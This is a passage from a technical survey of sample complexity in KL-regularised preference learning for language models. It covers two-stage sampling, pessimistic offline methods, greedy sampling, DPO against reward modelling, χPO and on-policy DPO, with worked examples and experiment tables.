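Zhao and colleagues expand the loss slightly differently and bound it by η times the mean of Δ² under a policy of the same intermediate kind. Either way, halving the reward error divides the loss by four. The variance form also shows that an error shared by all answers to a prompt does not add to the loss. This matters because such an error cannot be detected from comparisons.

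In the earlier example, two answers have rewards 0.2 and 0, and π0 gives them equally often. With η = 1, a learner that estimates the gap as 0.3 gives the better answer 57% of the time instead of 55%, and loses about 0.0012. If it estimates the gap as 0.25, it loses about 0.0003.

With n labels, the mean squared error of a fitted reward is of order (log N)/n. Here N is the *covering number*, the smallest number of reward functions needed for every candidate to be within a chosen distance of at least one of them. For a linear reward with d features, log N is about d, up to a logarithmic factor. The penalised loss is therefore of order η(log N)/n, so reaching a loss of ε takes about η(log N)/ε labels.

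Older proofs correctly bounded the loss by the average of Δ under π̂ minus its average under π*. This difference equals (1/η)(KL(π̂ ‖ π*) + KL(π* ‖ π̂)), so it is already second order. The two averages nearly cancel when π̂ is close to π*, but the proofs bounded each one separately, by a coverage ratio C times the typical error of 1/√n. This gave a loss bound of order C/√n, or order C²/ε² labels to reach a loss of ε.

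### Both rates in one lower bound

Zhao and colleagues also prove that every algorithm needs at least on the order of

min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · log N

samples on some problem. They prove this for observed rewards and for comparisons. The slower rate takes over once η exceeds 1/ε.

An argument that Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, uses for a related problem explains both terms. Suppose that π0 gives each of two answers half the time. The learner knows that their rewards differ by g but cannot tell which is better. Its safest choice is to keep giving each half the time, and it then loses

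(1/η) log cosh(ηg/2).

This loss is about ηg²/8 when ηg is small and about g/2 when ηg is large. After n comparisons, a gap g of order 1/√n is too small to detect, so the unavoidable loss is of order η/n or 1/√n, whichever is smaller. Setting this loss equal to ε gives the two terms of the lower bound. The factor log N comes from having many unrelated prompts, as the factor d did for the linear reward.

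The theorem for observed rewards assumes ε < 1/256 and η > 4. Some restriction of this kind is necessary because the reference policy π0 is already good enough when the penalty is very strong. A learner that estimates every reward as zero returns π0, so the formula for the loss applies to π0 with Δ = −r*. If rewards lie between 0 and B, their variance is at most B²/4, so the loss of π0 is at most ηB²/8. With B = 1 and ε = 0.01, π0 is good enough for any η up to 0.08.

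### Two rounds of labelling

The learned reward needs to be accurate on answers from π_s, a policy the learner does not know, but the first labels are for answers from π0. Zhao and colleagues therefore collect labels in two batches.

1. Draw m prompts and sample two answers to each from π0. Ask annotators to compare them.
2. Fit a reward by maximum likelihood and compute the best penalised policy for it. Call this the intermediate policy.
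3. Draw n new prompts, sample answers from the intermediate policy and collect labels on them.
4. Fit the reward again using all m + n labels, and return the best penalised policy for it.

The first batch has to bring the reward error below 1/η on every answer. Let D² be the largest ratio in the earlier coverage measure for reward functions. The squared error on any single answer is at most about D²(log N)/m, so m of order η²D² log N is enough.

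Both fitted rewards are now within 1/η of the truth, so the rewards behind the intermediate policy and π_s differ by at most 2/η on any answer. Multiplied by η, this difference changes the exponential by a factor of at most e² and the normalising sum by at most another e². The two policies' probabilities for any answer therefore differ by a factor of at most e⁴, or about 55. Labels on answers from the intermediate policy thus cover π_s, whichever policy it turns out to be, and a second batch of order η(log N)/ε reduces the loss to ε.

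The total is of order

(η²D² + η/ε) · log N.

Coverage appears only in the first term, which does not grow as ε shrinks. The same analysis gives ηD²(log N)/ε labels for a single batch drawn from π0 alone. For D² = 100, η = 1 and ε = 0.01, two batches need 200 log N labels and a single batch needs 10,000 log N, ignoring constants. At η = 10, two batches need 11,000 log N labels, most of them in the first batch, and a single batch needs 100,000 log N.

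The constants are larger for comparisons than for observed rewards, because the sizes of both batches include a factor of e^B instead of B². The analysis also assumes that the learner can compute the best penalised policy for any fitted reward, and it does not count the computation this takes.

Two batches are convenient for annotators, who can label each one while the model stays fixed. Zhao and colleagues contrast this two-batch approach with earlier hybrid methods, which start from a fixed dataset and then need further rounds, whose number can be proportional to the number of possible answers.

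If π0 covers only the policies within a given KL divergence of itself, with ratio C, their bound becomes Cηe^B(log N)/ε. This is smaller than the C²/ε² that follows from Song and colleagues' analysis, as long as η is well below C/ε. But C again multiplies 1/ε, and it is an open question whether the dependence on C could be made additive under this weaker condition.

A small simulation with comparisons supports the two-batch design. Prompts were random unit vectors in 10 dimensions, each with the same 5 possible answers. The reward was the inner product of the prompt with a hidden vector of length 5 for the answer. Zhao and colleagues ran every setting 10 times. Two-stage sampling with equal batches had a much smaller loss than collecting the same number of labels on answers from π0, and the number of labels needed depended strongly on the strength of the penalty. They compared the curves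 without estimating an exponent, so the simulation is weak evidence for the rate η/ε.

### Fixed data and pessimism

*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combines the penalty with pessimism for developers who have a fixed dataset and cannot collect a second batch. Its algorithm, *KL-PCB*, fits a reward to ratings of answers from π0. It then subtracts from each answer's estimated reward a confidence width that is large where the data are sparse, and returns the policy that maximises the lowered reward minus the penalty.

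Pessimism was already useful for plain reward, as pessimistic MLE showed. Here it also removes the unknown policy π_s from the bound. With high probability the lowered reward never exceeds the true one, so Δ ≤ 0 for every answer. Let G(t) be the mean of Δ² over answers from π_t. Its derivative is

G′(t) = η(E[Δ³] − E[Δ²]E[Δ]),

which is η times the covariance of Δ² and Δ. For a quantity that is never positive, the square falls as the quantity rises, so this covariance cannot be positive. G is therefore largest at t = 0, where π_t is the best policy π*, and the loss is at most η times the mean of Δ² under π*.

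Compared with π*, the learned policy gives less probability to the answers whose rewards the learner has underestimated most. With an ordinary estimate, the learner may instead overestimate the reward of a poorly sampled answer, and the learned policy then gives that answer more often, even though the error in its estimated reward is large.

Single-policy coverage is now enough. For observed rewards, KL-PCB needs about

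η D*² (log N)/ε

samples, where D*² is the average of the coverage measure over answers from π*. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove a nearly matching lower bound of order C · min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · log N for data from π0, where C is the largest value of π*(a|x)/π0(a|x). The coverage factor is therefore unavoidable with fixed data. The two-stage algorithm escapes it at small ε only because its second batch contains answers from a better policy.

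An appendix adapts the method to comparisons by fitting the reward by maximum likelihood and then proceeding in the same way. The reward estimate can now be off by a constant for each prompt, so it is pessimistic only up to that constant, but the constant cancels in the policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the rate is again η/ε times the single-policy coverage C, and a lower bound matches it in η, C and ε when ε is small.

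In simulations with two answers, doubling the data roughly halved the loss of KL-PCB, as the theory predicts. The team also tried the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a reference policy that chose digits uniformly and a skewed one that chose zero more than half the time. The skewed policy led to larger losses on small samples, but the difference faded as the sample grew. This is a mild test of coverage, since even the skewed policy gave every digit at least half its uniform probability.

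### Other penalties

Zhao, Ji and colleagues also obtain the fast rate for penalties that average f(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)) over answers from π0, where f curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola. An example is the χ² penalty, with f(z) = (z − 1)²/2. The number of ratings or comparisons needed is then of order η(log N)/ε, with no coverage factor, even without pessimism.

This is because such a penalty is very large for policies that favor answers π0 rarely gives. If π0 gives an answer once in a thousand tries, a policy that always gives it has a KL divergence of 6.9 from π0, but a χ² divergence of about 500. Both the best policy and the learned one therefore keep to answers that are common in the data. Learning is faster partly because the learned policy is compared with a best policy that is itself kept close to π0.

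Fast rates also hold for other penalties. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) swaps the two policies in the KL divergence and again obtains a rate of order 1/ε under single-policy coverage. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) studies comparisons gathered during learning and proves fast rates for any strongly convex penalty, under a preference model that does not require a single reward.

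### Greedy sampling without a confidence bound

Confidence widths are hard to compute for a neural network, so a method that doesn't need them would be useful. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* analyses the simplest method for learning from comparisons, which fits the reward by maximum likelihood and returns the policy that is best for that estimate once the penalty is included. The method is "greedy" because it uses the estimated reward without adjusting for uncertainty, but the policy it returns is still random.

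If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy of the form π0 exp(ηr), rescaled to sum to one, gives each answer between e^(−η) and e^η times its probability under π0. The unknown policy π_s has this form, so data from π0 always cover it to some extent. These conditions exclude the four-answer example from the previous section, where greedy learning failed because the policy could always choose an answer whose reward depended on one comparison. A policy of this form cannot raise any answer's probability by more than a factor of e^η.

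For comparisons of answers from π0, the guarantee requires

n ≥ 6η e^(2η+1) log(N/δ)/ε,

where δ is the probability of failure. The factor in front of log(N/δ)/ε is about 120 at η = 1 and 1.8 million at η = 5. So at η = 5 and ε = 0.01, the bound asks for 180 million labels times log(N/δ), far more than the 10,000 suggested by 1/ε². Its dependence on ε is better, but at moderate η this only pays off for extremely small ε.

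Part of this exponential factor is unavoidable for methods that use only data from π0. The lower bound of Zhao, Ji and colleagues holds for coverage ratios up to e^(η/4), so on the worst problems any such method needs a number of comparisons exponential in η. KL-PCB needs many more comparisons only if π0 covers the best policy poorly, while the guarantee for greedy sampling includes the exponential factor on every problem.

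The method also works when the learner gathers comparisons as it goes. Its total penalised loss over T rounds then grows only like log T, again with a factor exponential in η. In simulations with six answers, greedy sampling had a slightly higher total loss than optimistic methods. All the runs used η = 1, where e^(2η) is only about 7, so they could not show how the loss grows as the penalty weakens.

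### Matching bounds for strong and weak penalties

For observed rewards and a finite list of answers, the dependence on η is now almost completely known. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, consider S prompts with A answers each and no features linking them. Their version of KL-PCB averages the ratings of each answer and subtracts a width that shrinks as the ratings accumulate. Up to logarithms, its loss after n ratings is

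- ηSAC/n if η is below √(n/(SAC)), and
- √(SAC/n) if η is above it.

Solving for n gives SAC · min(η/ε, 1/ε²). Ji and colleagues prove matching lower bounds in both ranges, again up to logarithms, if η and n are large enough relative to the other quantities. When the answers have no features in common, their analysis improves on the general guarantee for KL-PCB by a factor of SA.

The factor A arises for a different reason in each range. Under a strong penalty, the best policy gives every answer with a probability that depends on that answer's reward, so the learner must estimate all the rewards well, and the errors in its estimates add up.

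Under a weak penalty, the problem is close to maximising plain reward, for which the known rate is √(SC/n), without the factor A. The rates differ because C depends on how the policy handles ties. Suppose a prompt has 30 answers, which π0 gives equally often, and 10 of them are equally good and better than the rest. A plain-reward policy may pick just one of the 10, which makes C = 30. Even a very weak KL penalty favours spreading probability over all 10, which makes C = 3. The factor A offsets this smaller C, since the penalty does not make the problem ten times easier.

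The table compares the four results. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the reward range.

| Method | Feedback | Source of the answers | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage sampling | Ratings or comparisons | π0, then the intermediate policy | (η²D² + η/ε) log N |
| KL-PCB | Ratings, with an extension to comparisons | π0 | ηD*²(log N)/ε |
| Greedy sampling | Comparisons | π0 | ηe^(2η)(log N)/ε |
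| KL-PCB for S prompts and A answers | Ratings | π0 | SAC · min(η/ε, 1/ε²) |

### Why plain reward still takes 1/ε²

Zhu and colleagues proved that learning from fixed comparisons takes at least about 1/ε² labels when loss is measured in plain reward. The faster rate does not contradict this, because it applies to loss measured against the penalised optimum. Getting close to the best plain reward requires weakening the penalty, which removes the advantage of the faster rate.

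Suppose the best plain-reward policy never makes an answer more than C times as likely as π0 does. Its KL divergence from π0 is then at most log C, so its penalty is at most (log C)/η. The penalised optimum has at least as high a value of the penalised objective, so its plain reward is within (log C)/η of the best. Choosing η of order (log C)/ε reduces this difference to ε.

Some problems need η to be this large. Suppose the better of two answers has a reward 2ε higher than the other, and π0 gives it with probability 1/C. At η = log(C − 1)/(2ε), the penalised optimum still gives the worse answer half the time and loses ε in plain reward. Substituting η = (log C)/ε into the fast rate η/ε gives (log C)/ε², which is the old 1/ε² rate up to a logarithmic factor. Liu makes the same point about problems with many steps, where the requirement is proportional to 1/(ε · max(ε, 1/η)), which equals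 η/ε when η is at most 1/ε and 1/ε² when η is larger.

In the two-answer problem, when π0 gives each answer half the time, setting (1/η) log cosh(ηg/2) equal to ε = 0.01 gives the largest gap g that a learner can ignore while losing no more than ε. The table lists this gap and the number of comparisons needed to identify the better answer at that gap with 95% confidence, by the normal approximation used earlier.

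| Objective | Largest gap the learner can ignore | Labels to detect that gap | min(η/ε, 1/ε²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised, η = 1 | 0.28 | about 130 | 100 |
| Penalised, η = 100 | 0.033 | about 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Plain reward | 0.02 | about 27,000 | 10,000 |

At η = 1 the learner can ignore any gap below 0.28, because the penalised optimum hardly favours the better answer. With a gap of 0.2, the optimum gives the better answer only 55% of the time and so loses 0.09 in plain reward, nine times ε. At η = 100 the optimum loses almost nothing, but the learner has to detect much smaller gaps, which takes about 75 times as many labels. If π0 gives the better answer only once in a thousand tries, even η = 100 may be too small. The bound on the loss in plain reward, (log C)/η, is then 0.07, and lowering it to 0.01 takes η of about 690.

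The meaning of n can also differ between papers. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) bounds the penalised loss by order 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts. This rate looks slower than η/n, but the two are not directly comparable, because the learner is given the true reward of every answer and the bound therefore does not show how many human labels are needed.

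### When one answer is clearly best

The rate 1/ε² comes from problems in which the best answer is only about ε better than the alternatives. If every prompt has a clear winner, the chance of picking the wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of labels, as it does for a single pair by Hoeffding's inequality. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, extends this result to greedy learning from comparisons.

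Kang's learner fits a reward and computes the penalised policy as usual, but the loss in the analysis depends only on the answer with the highest fitted reward. The loss is the reward of the best answer minus the reward of this chosen answer, without the penalty. The main assumption is a uniform gap, meaning that for every candidate reward function and essentially every prompt, the best answer's reward exceeds every other answer's by at least a fixed amount.

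With n comparisons of answers from π0, the expected loss is then at most a constant times e^(−cn), so reaching a loss of ε takes about log(1/ε) comparisons. If the learner gathers comparisons from its own changing policy, its total loss stays bounded no matter how long it runs. The penalised loss can keep shrinking after the top choice is settled, because the probabilities of all the other answers still need adjusting.

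The constant c can be very small. For the two answers with a gap of 0.2, where the learner knows the size of the gap but not its sign, Kang's formula gives about 4.5 million comparisons for an expected loss of 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality gives about 1,200, including the half of the pairs in which π0 produces the same answer twice. The theorem describes how the number of comparisons needed grows as ε shrinks, but its constants don't indicate how large a real dataset must be.

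Kang tested the prediction with six answers, five-dimensional prompts and up to 1,000 comparisons, repeating the experiment 200 times. An exponential curve fitted the falling loss better than a curve proportional to 1/n, with R² of 0.88 against 0.66 on a logarithmic scale. The test problem was favourable, because Kang searched randomly generated problems for one with a gap of at least 0.2 on every prompt. The fitted class also broke the theorem's assumption, since it included a reward that scores all answers equally. The assumption is demanding for a language model too, because two paraphrases of the best answer may be almost equally good. A method that confuses them loses hardly any reward but fails to find the unique winner that the theorem requires.

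## Fixed data against data drawn from the policy being trained

The methods so far fit a reward and then compute the best policy for it. For a language model, the second step takes a lot of compute because the model generates answers throughout training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips this step and fits the policy directly to the labelled comparisons. With the same labels, it can return the same policy as reward modelling or a far worse one, depending on which policies it can choose from. Sampling answers from the model during training removes some of this risk, even if nobody labels them. If people do label them, poor coverage by the reference policy adds to the number of labels needed instead of multiplying it.

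### The DPO loss

The penalised optimum satisfies r*(x, a) = (1/η) log(π*(a|x)/π0(a|x)), up to a shift for each prompt. The same formula assigns an *implicit reward* to any policy π,

r_π(x, a) = (1/η) log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)),

and π is the best penalised policy for that reward. Rafailov and colleagues put r_π into the Bradley-Terry likelihood, where the shift cancels, and obtain the DPO loss

−Σ log σ(r_π(x, preferred answer) − r_π(x, rejected answer)).

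This is the negative log-likelihood used to fit a reward model, with r_π in place of r. DPO is therefore also a maximum likelihood fit that assumes one shared reward and pools annotators' labels. Under mild conditions, it doesn't rule out any reward function, because each one equals r_π for some policy, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt.

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is weighted by σ(r_π(rejected) − r_π(preferred)), the probability of the opposite label under the current implicit reward. The weight is 0.05 if the implicit reward already favours the preferred answer by 3, and 0.95 if it favours the rejected answer by 3. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model can degenerate without this weighting.

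Suppose a developer starts from a class of reward functions and lets DPO choose among the best penalised policies for those rewards. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) points out that DPO is then equivalent to fitting the reward by maximum likelihood and returning the best penalised policy for it. This is greedy sampling, so the guarantee from the previous section applies, including its factor of e^(2η). In practice the policy and reward classes rarely match, because a network trained as a policy and one trained as a reward model can represent different things.

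### When the policy and the reward have different features

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compare the two methods when the reward is linear in d_R features and the log-probabilities of the policy are linear in d_P features, apart from the normalising term. If both classes contain the truth and every optimisation is exact, their bounds on the penalised loss are, leaving out logarithms and smaller terms,

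- Λ_R √(d_R/n) for reward modelling, and
- η Λ_P d_P/n for DPO.

The factors Λ_R and Λ_P grow when any direction in feature space is poorly sampled, whether or not the best policy depends on it. Nika and colleagues conclude that reward modelling does better when n is smaller than the dimension, and that DPO does better when n is much larger.

The second half of that conclusion is wrong. When the two classes match, the methods return the same policy, so they must learn at the same rate. The variance formula from the previous section gives reward modelling a penalised loss of order η d_R/n too, so the 1/√n rate comes from a looser proof. The remaining difference is between d_R and d_P. To get within ε of the best plain reward, DPO needs η of order √(n/d_P) and therefore about d_P/ε² labels, while reward modelling needs about d_R/ε². If people judge answers by 100 features and the policy has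 2,048, DPO's bound is about 20 times larger, ignoring differences in coverage.

The comparison changes again if no linear reward is correct. If the best linear reward is wrong by at most ε_app on any answer, reward modelling may lose a further 2ε_app, however many labels it has. Nika and colleagues show that the extra loss for DPO is at most of order (1/η) KL(π_θ* ‖ π*), where π_θ* is the best policy in the class. They observe that this bound goes to zero if η grows with n and the divergence stays bounded.

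That proviso is strong. The quantity (1/η) KL(π_θ* ‖ π*) is exactly the penalised loss of π_θ*, and π* becomes more extreme as η grows. If two answers have identical features but rewards of 1 and 0, every policy in the class gives them equal probability, and the loss, (1/η) log cosh(η/2), rises towards 1/2 as η grows. DPO has a clear advantage only when the policy's features can express π* but the reward's features cannot express r*, in which case DPO's extra loss is zero.

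The opposite mistake, a policy class that is too small, can make DPO perform badly. In one example, a prompt has three answers with rewards 0, 1 and −5. The reference policy gives the third answer with probability 0.001 and splits the rest equally between the other two. The policy has a single weight, and the answers' features are 0, 1 and 3, so it cannot favour the second answer without favouring the third even more.

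With η = 3 and unlimited labels, DPO's weight depends almost entirely on comparisons between the first two answers, and the resulting policy gives the third answer 37% of the time. The policy's average reward is −1.2, compared with 0.49 for the reference policy. A reward model with a separate reward for each answer would learn all three rewards correctly. Optimising the same one-weight policy against that model gives an average reward of about 0.67, because the optimisation scores the answers the policy gives.

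### Answers missing from the data

If π0 never gives the third answer, the DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the first two, so comparisons don't limit how often DPO's policy gives the third. A policy can move half the probability of each of the first two answers to the third without changing the loss. Its KL divergence from π0 is then infinite, and its penalised value is minus infinity.

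Song and colleagues prove that this can happen even if the implicit reward is accurate on answers from π0, with no allowance for a shift and a mean squared error of ε_dpo. Lowering the implicit reward of both sampled answers by √ε_dpo is enough to move a share 1 − e^(−η√ε_dpo) of the policy's probability to answers that π0 never gives. With η = 10 and √ε_dpo = 0.01, that share is about 10%.

All-policy coverage rules this out. Song and colleagues show that if no policy raises the probability of any answer by more than a factor of C, DPO's penalised loss is at most of order C√ε_dpo. For a language model this bound is too loose to be useful, because C can be as large as the 10^470 computed earlier.

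Reward modelling needs less coverage if the learned reward is bounded. When its size is at most R′, the best penalised policy has a KL divergence of at most 2ηR′ from π0, so π0 only has to cover policies within that distance. Song and colleagues acknowledge that an unbounded learned reward would fail in the same way as DPO. Developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's output, but nothing comparable limits DPO's implicit reward. Coverage within the permitted distance can still be poor, since a policy with a modest KL divergence from π0 may make some answers exponentially more likely than π0 does.

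This analysis also suggests a fix that needs no extra preference labels. *Hybrid preference optimisation* (HyPO) keeps the DPO loss on the labelled comparisons and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh, unlabelled answers from the current policy. Song and colleagues tested it on TL;DR, a dataset of posts to summarise, using Pythia models of two sizes, with three random seeds.

| Model | Method | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | KL from π0 |
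|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 45 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49 |

HyPO used no extra labels, so the improvement came from controlling the policy on answers that nobody had compared. Full reinforcement learning against a reward model still had a higher win rate on this task, but it required training additional networks.

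### A stronger penalty

Huang and colleagues keep the data fixed and change the penalty. Their method, *χ²-preference optimisation* (χPO), differs from DPO mainly by replacing log z with z + log z, where z = π(a|x)/π0(a|x). It also clips the resulting reward differences.

The new expression comes from penalising the sum of the χ² and KL divergences. For a penalty (1/η) E[f(z)] over answers from π0, the best policy satisfies r* = (1/η) f′(z) plus a shift, provided f keeps every probability above zero. The χ² penalty alone can make some probabilities exactly zero, where the identity fails. Adding the KL term keeps them positive, and the derivative of the combined f(z) = (z − 1)²/2 + z log z is z + log z.

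The χ² divergence is useful because it measures how much larger errors in the fitted reward can be on answers from a policy π than on answers from π0. Let s be the root mean square error of the fitted reward differences on answers from π0, and let C_π be the average of π/π0 over answers from π, which equals 1 + 2χ². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average error on answers from π is at most of order s√C_π. The fitted reward may overrate a policy that favors poorly sampled answers by that amount, but the objective also subtracts a penalty of χ²/η. The penalty grows like C_π and the error only like √C_π, so the penalty eventually outweighs the error. The remaining overestimate is at most of order s + ηs² for every policy.

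The penalty also costs the target policy about C/η, where C is its own value of C_π. The total loss is therefore of order s√C + C/η + ηs², and choosing η = √C/s reduces it to s√C. For a fixed reward range and a list of N policies, s² is of order (log N)/n. Reaching a plain reward within ε of the target thus takes about

C (log N)/ε²

labels, with single-policy coverage instead of all-policy coverage. Choosing the right η requires knowing C. Without it, Huang and colleagues can guarantee only a bound with C² in place of C. The number of labels also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range.

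Their example has one prompt and four answers. The reference policy gives a safe answer half the time, each of two risky answers with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, and a poor answer the rest of the time. The safe answer has reward 1/2 and the poor one 0. One risky answer has reward 1 and the other 0, but the learner does not know which. There is about a 13% chance that no comparison includes either risky answer, and the learner may then pick the risky answer with reward 0 as best.

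For n = 1,000 and η = 20, DPO gives this worthless answer 96% of the time. With the same mistaken reward, χPO gives it 0.5% of the time and gives the safe answer on nearly all the remaining tries. Under the KL penalty, a reward advantage can increase an answer's probability exponentially, while under the χ² penalty the probability can grow only in proportion to η.

Huang and colleagues prove that DPO fails in this example when η ≥ 2 log n. At η = log n, however, its loss relative to the safe answer is only about 1/√n, the same order as their guarantee for χPO, so the example does not rule out DPO at every η. They also give a more elaborate construction in which no η works, and show that adding a supervised loss on answers from π0, a popular remedy, fails there too.

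DPO at η = 20 lowers the probability of both answers in the data, and the safe one falls from 50% to 4%. Developers have often seen DPO reduce the probability of preferred and rejected answers together. Here the cause is a false extrapolation. Song and colleagues describe a case with linear features where the same pattern is desirable, because the comparisons correctly imply that an answer outside the data is best. The falling probabilities alone are not enough to determine which case applies.

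### Labelling the policy's own answers

HyPO samples from the current policy but does not collect preference labels for those samples. In each round, *on-policy DPO* samples two answers per prompt from the current policy, collects labels for them and minimises the DPO loss on the new batch, with π0 still as the reference. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun, Lee and Jun, 2026) analyses this procedure.

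Their policies form the *linear softmax* class,

π_θ(a|x) ∝ π0(a|x) exp(θᵀφ(x, a)),

where the feature vectors φ have length at most 1 and the weights θ have size at most R. The target π* is the penalised optimum, with weights θ*, so rewards equal θ*ᵀφ/η up to a shift. If rewards have a fixed range, R is of the same order as η.

Coverage here is measured on features. Let V(π) be the covariance matrix of the features of answers from π, centred within each prompt. A policy π covers π* with constant C if, in every direction, the variance under π* is at most C times the variance under π. C*(r) is the smallest C that works for every policy whose weights lie within distance r of θ*. It is 1 at r = 0 and at most e^(2r).

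For offline methods, Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound using one prompt and d answers. The target is nearly uniform, but the reference policy π0 gives one answer about e^R times as often as each of the others, so comparisons between two rare answers are scarce. On some problem, every method that sees n comparisons from π0 has an expected error in θ, measured by the sum of absolute differences, of at least order d√(C*(R)/n). The KL divergence of its learned policy from the target is at least of order min(C*(R)/n, 1/d²). Reducing the error in θ to ε therefore takes at least on the order of C*(R)/ε² labels, and C*(R) is about e^R in this example.

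On-policy sampling escapes this bound because each batch improves the coverage of the next. Suppose the current weights are within r_k of θ*. After n new labels, the fitted reward differences are accurate on answers from the current policy. Their mean squared error is proportional to the variance of (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀφ under that policy. Moving from the current policy to π* multiplies this variance by at most C*(r_k), so the new distance satisfies

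r_{k+1}² = A · C*(r_k)/n,

where A collects the dimension, the noise and logarithms. A smaller distance gives better coverage, which makes the next estimate more accurate.

For example, let C*(r) = e^r, R = 7 and A/n = 0.0057. The distance falls from 7 to 2.5, then to 0.26 and 0.086, while the coverage constant falls from 1,100 to 12, 1.3 and 1.1. The distance then settles at about 0.079. Coverage is now almost perfect, and the remaining error comes from the noise in a single batch.

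### The theorem and its limit

The full theorem assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that π* belongs to the class, and that every eigenvalue of V(π*) is at least λ > 0. Distances use a p-norm with p between 1 and 2, where p = 2 is ordinary length. The square root of C*(r) must be convex in r, and both R and √C*(R) must be at least of order η. For a chosen decay factor q between 0 and 1, a number of rounds K and a failure probability δ, define

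ξ_n = (52 e^(4R/η) d^(2/p) / (λq²n)) · log(9RKn/(ηδ)).

If ξ_n is at most a small constant divided by C*(R), then after K rounds of n new comparisons each, with probability at least 1 − δ,

KL(π̂_K ‖ π*) ≤ ‖θ̂_K − θ*‖² ≤ max(e²η²ξ_n, R²q^(2K)).

The second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The first depends on the batch size and does not shrink with more rounds.

In their introduction, Kim and colleagues give the total number of labels as C*(R) log(1/ε), which would mean that halving ε costs only one or two extra rounds. That cannot be the whole cost when labels are noisy. The corollary that follows the theorem has the missing term. When R and η are of the same order, the total is

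max(R²/ε², C*(R) log(R/ε)),

leaving out logarithms and factors of dimension. The batches stay the same size from round to round, but a developer who wants a smaller ε must make all of them larger from the start. The table takes R = 7 and C*(R) = e^7, or about 1,100, and leaves out constants.

| Error ε in θ | Offline, C*/ε² | On-policy, coverage term | On-policy, noise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110,000 | 4,700 | 4,900 |
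| 0.03 | 1.2 million | 6,000 | 54,000 |
| 0.01 | 11 million | 7,200 | 490,000 |

At small ε, both methods need four times as many labels to halve the error. Kim and colleagues describe the separation between them as exponential, but that is true only of the factor that multiplies coverage, which is 1/ε² offline and log(1/ε) on-policy. The ratio of total labels, offline to on-policy, levels off at C*(R)/R², which is about 22 in this example but can be very large when coverage is very poor.

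The 1/ε² rate here is for the error in θ, not the shortfall in value. Since the penalised loss is KL/η, an error of √(ηε) in θ is small enough for a loss of ε. When R = η, the noise term becomes η/ε, the fast rate of the previous section, which no method can improve in general. So on-policy DPO has a bound of the same form as two-stage sampling, and coverage appears in a separate term that hardly depends on ε.

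Equal batches waste labels because the batch needed to shrink the distance r by a fixed factor is proportional to C*(r)/r², which varies with r. If C*(r) = e^r, this ratio is 22 at r = 7, 1.8 at r = 2 and 110 at r = 0.1. Labels are most needed at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters. Kim and colleagues show that if C*(r) grows faster than r², about log R rounds with shrinking batches, followed by one large final batch, reach the same accuracy. The total number of labels is then of the order of the first batch plus the last, and the number of rounds no longer depends on ε.

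### Two rounds with a fixed design

The bound no longer depends on coverage if half of each batch comes from a distribution chosen in advance. Kim and colleagues build this distribution from a *G-optimal design*, which spreads samples over inputs to minimize the largest prediction variance. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that this minimum, suitably scaled, is exactly d for d features.

Comparisons only measure differences between answers to the same prompt, so the construction has two stages. The first stage finds a design over the answers to each prompt and subtracts that design's average features from the features of each answer. The second stage finds a design on these centred features, which determines how often to use each prompt. The largest scaled variance of the combined design is at most d².

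The learner runs two rounds of DPO. In each round, half the comparisons come from the current policy and half from the design. The designed half of the first batch makes the first fitted policy accurate enough to cover π*. The second batch, sampled partly from that policy, makes the second fit precise. When rewards have a fixed range and ε is at most of order 1/d, about dR²/ε² comparisons per round are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The error is now measured by its variance under π*, so the bound contains neither C*(R) nor λ.

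The design is hard to compute for a language model because it requires optimising over all possible answers to every prompt. Kim and colleagues leave open whether some structure in the features could remove the need to go through all the prompts. The sampler has a guarantee, but their language-model experiments use ordinary on-policy sampling.

### Tests on language models

The first experiment used TL;DR, with a Pythia-1.4B model as the policy and a Pythia-6.9B reward model in place of human annotators. On-policy DPO ran for five rounds with η = 10, generating and labelling two new summaries per prompt in each round. Offline DPO made five passes over the first round's data. Over five runs, the on-policy model improved substantially in reward and win rate, as judged by GPT-5 mini. The offline model stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass.

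The second experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, with labels or scores from the reward model ArmoRM. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length. Before this training, the model scored 32.0%.

| Method | Offline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.3 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
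| Preference distillation | 36.5 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL | 33.9 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL with calibration | – | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

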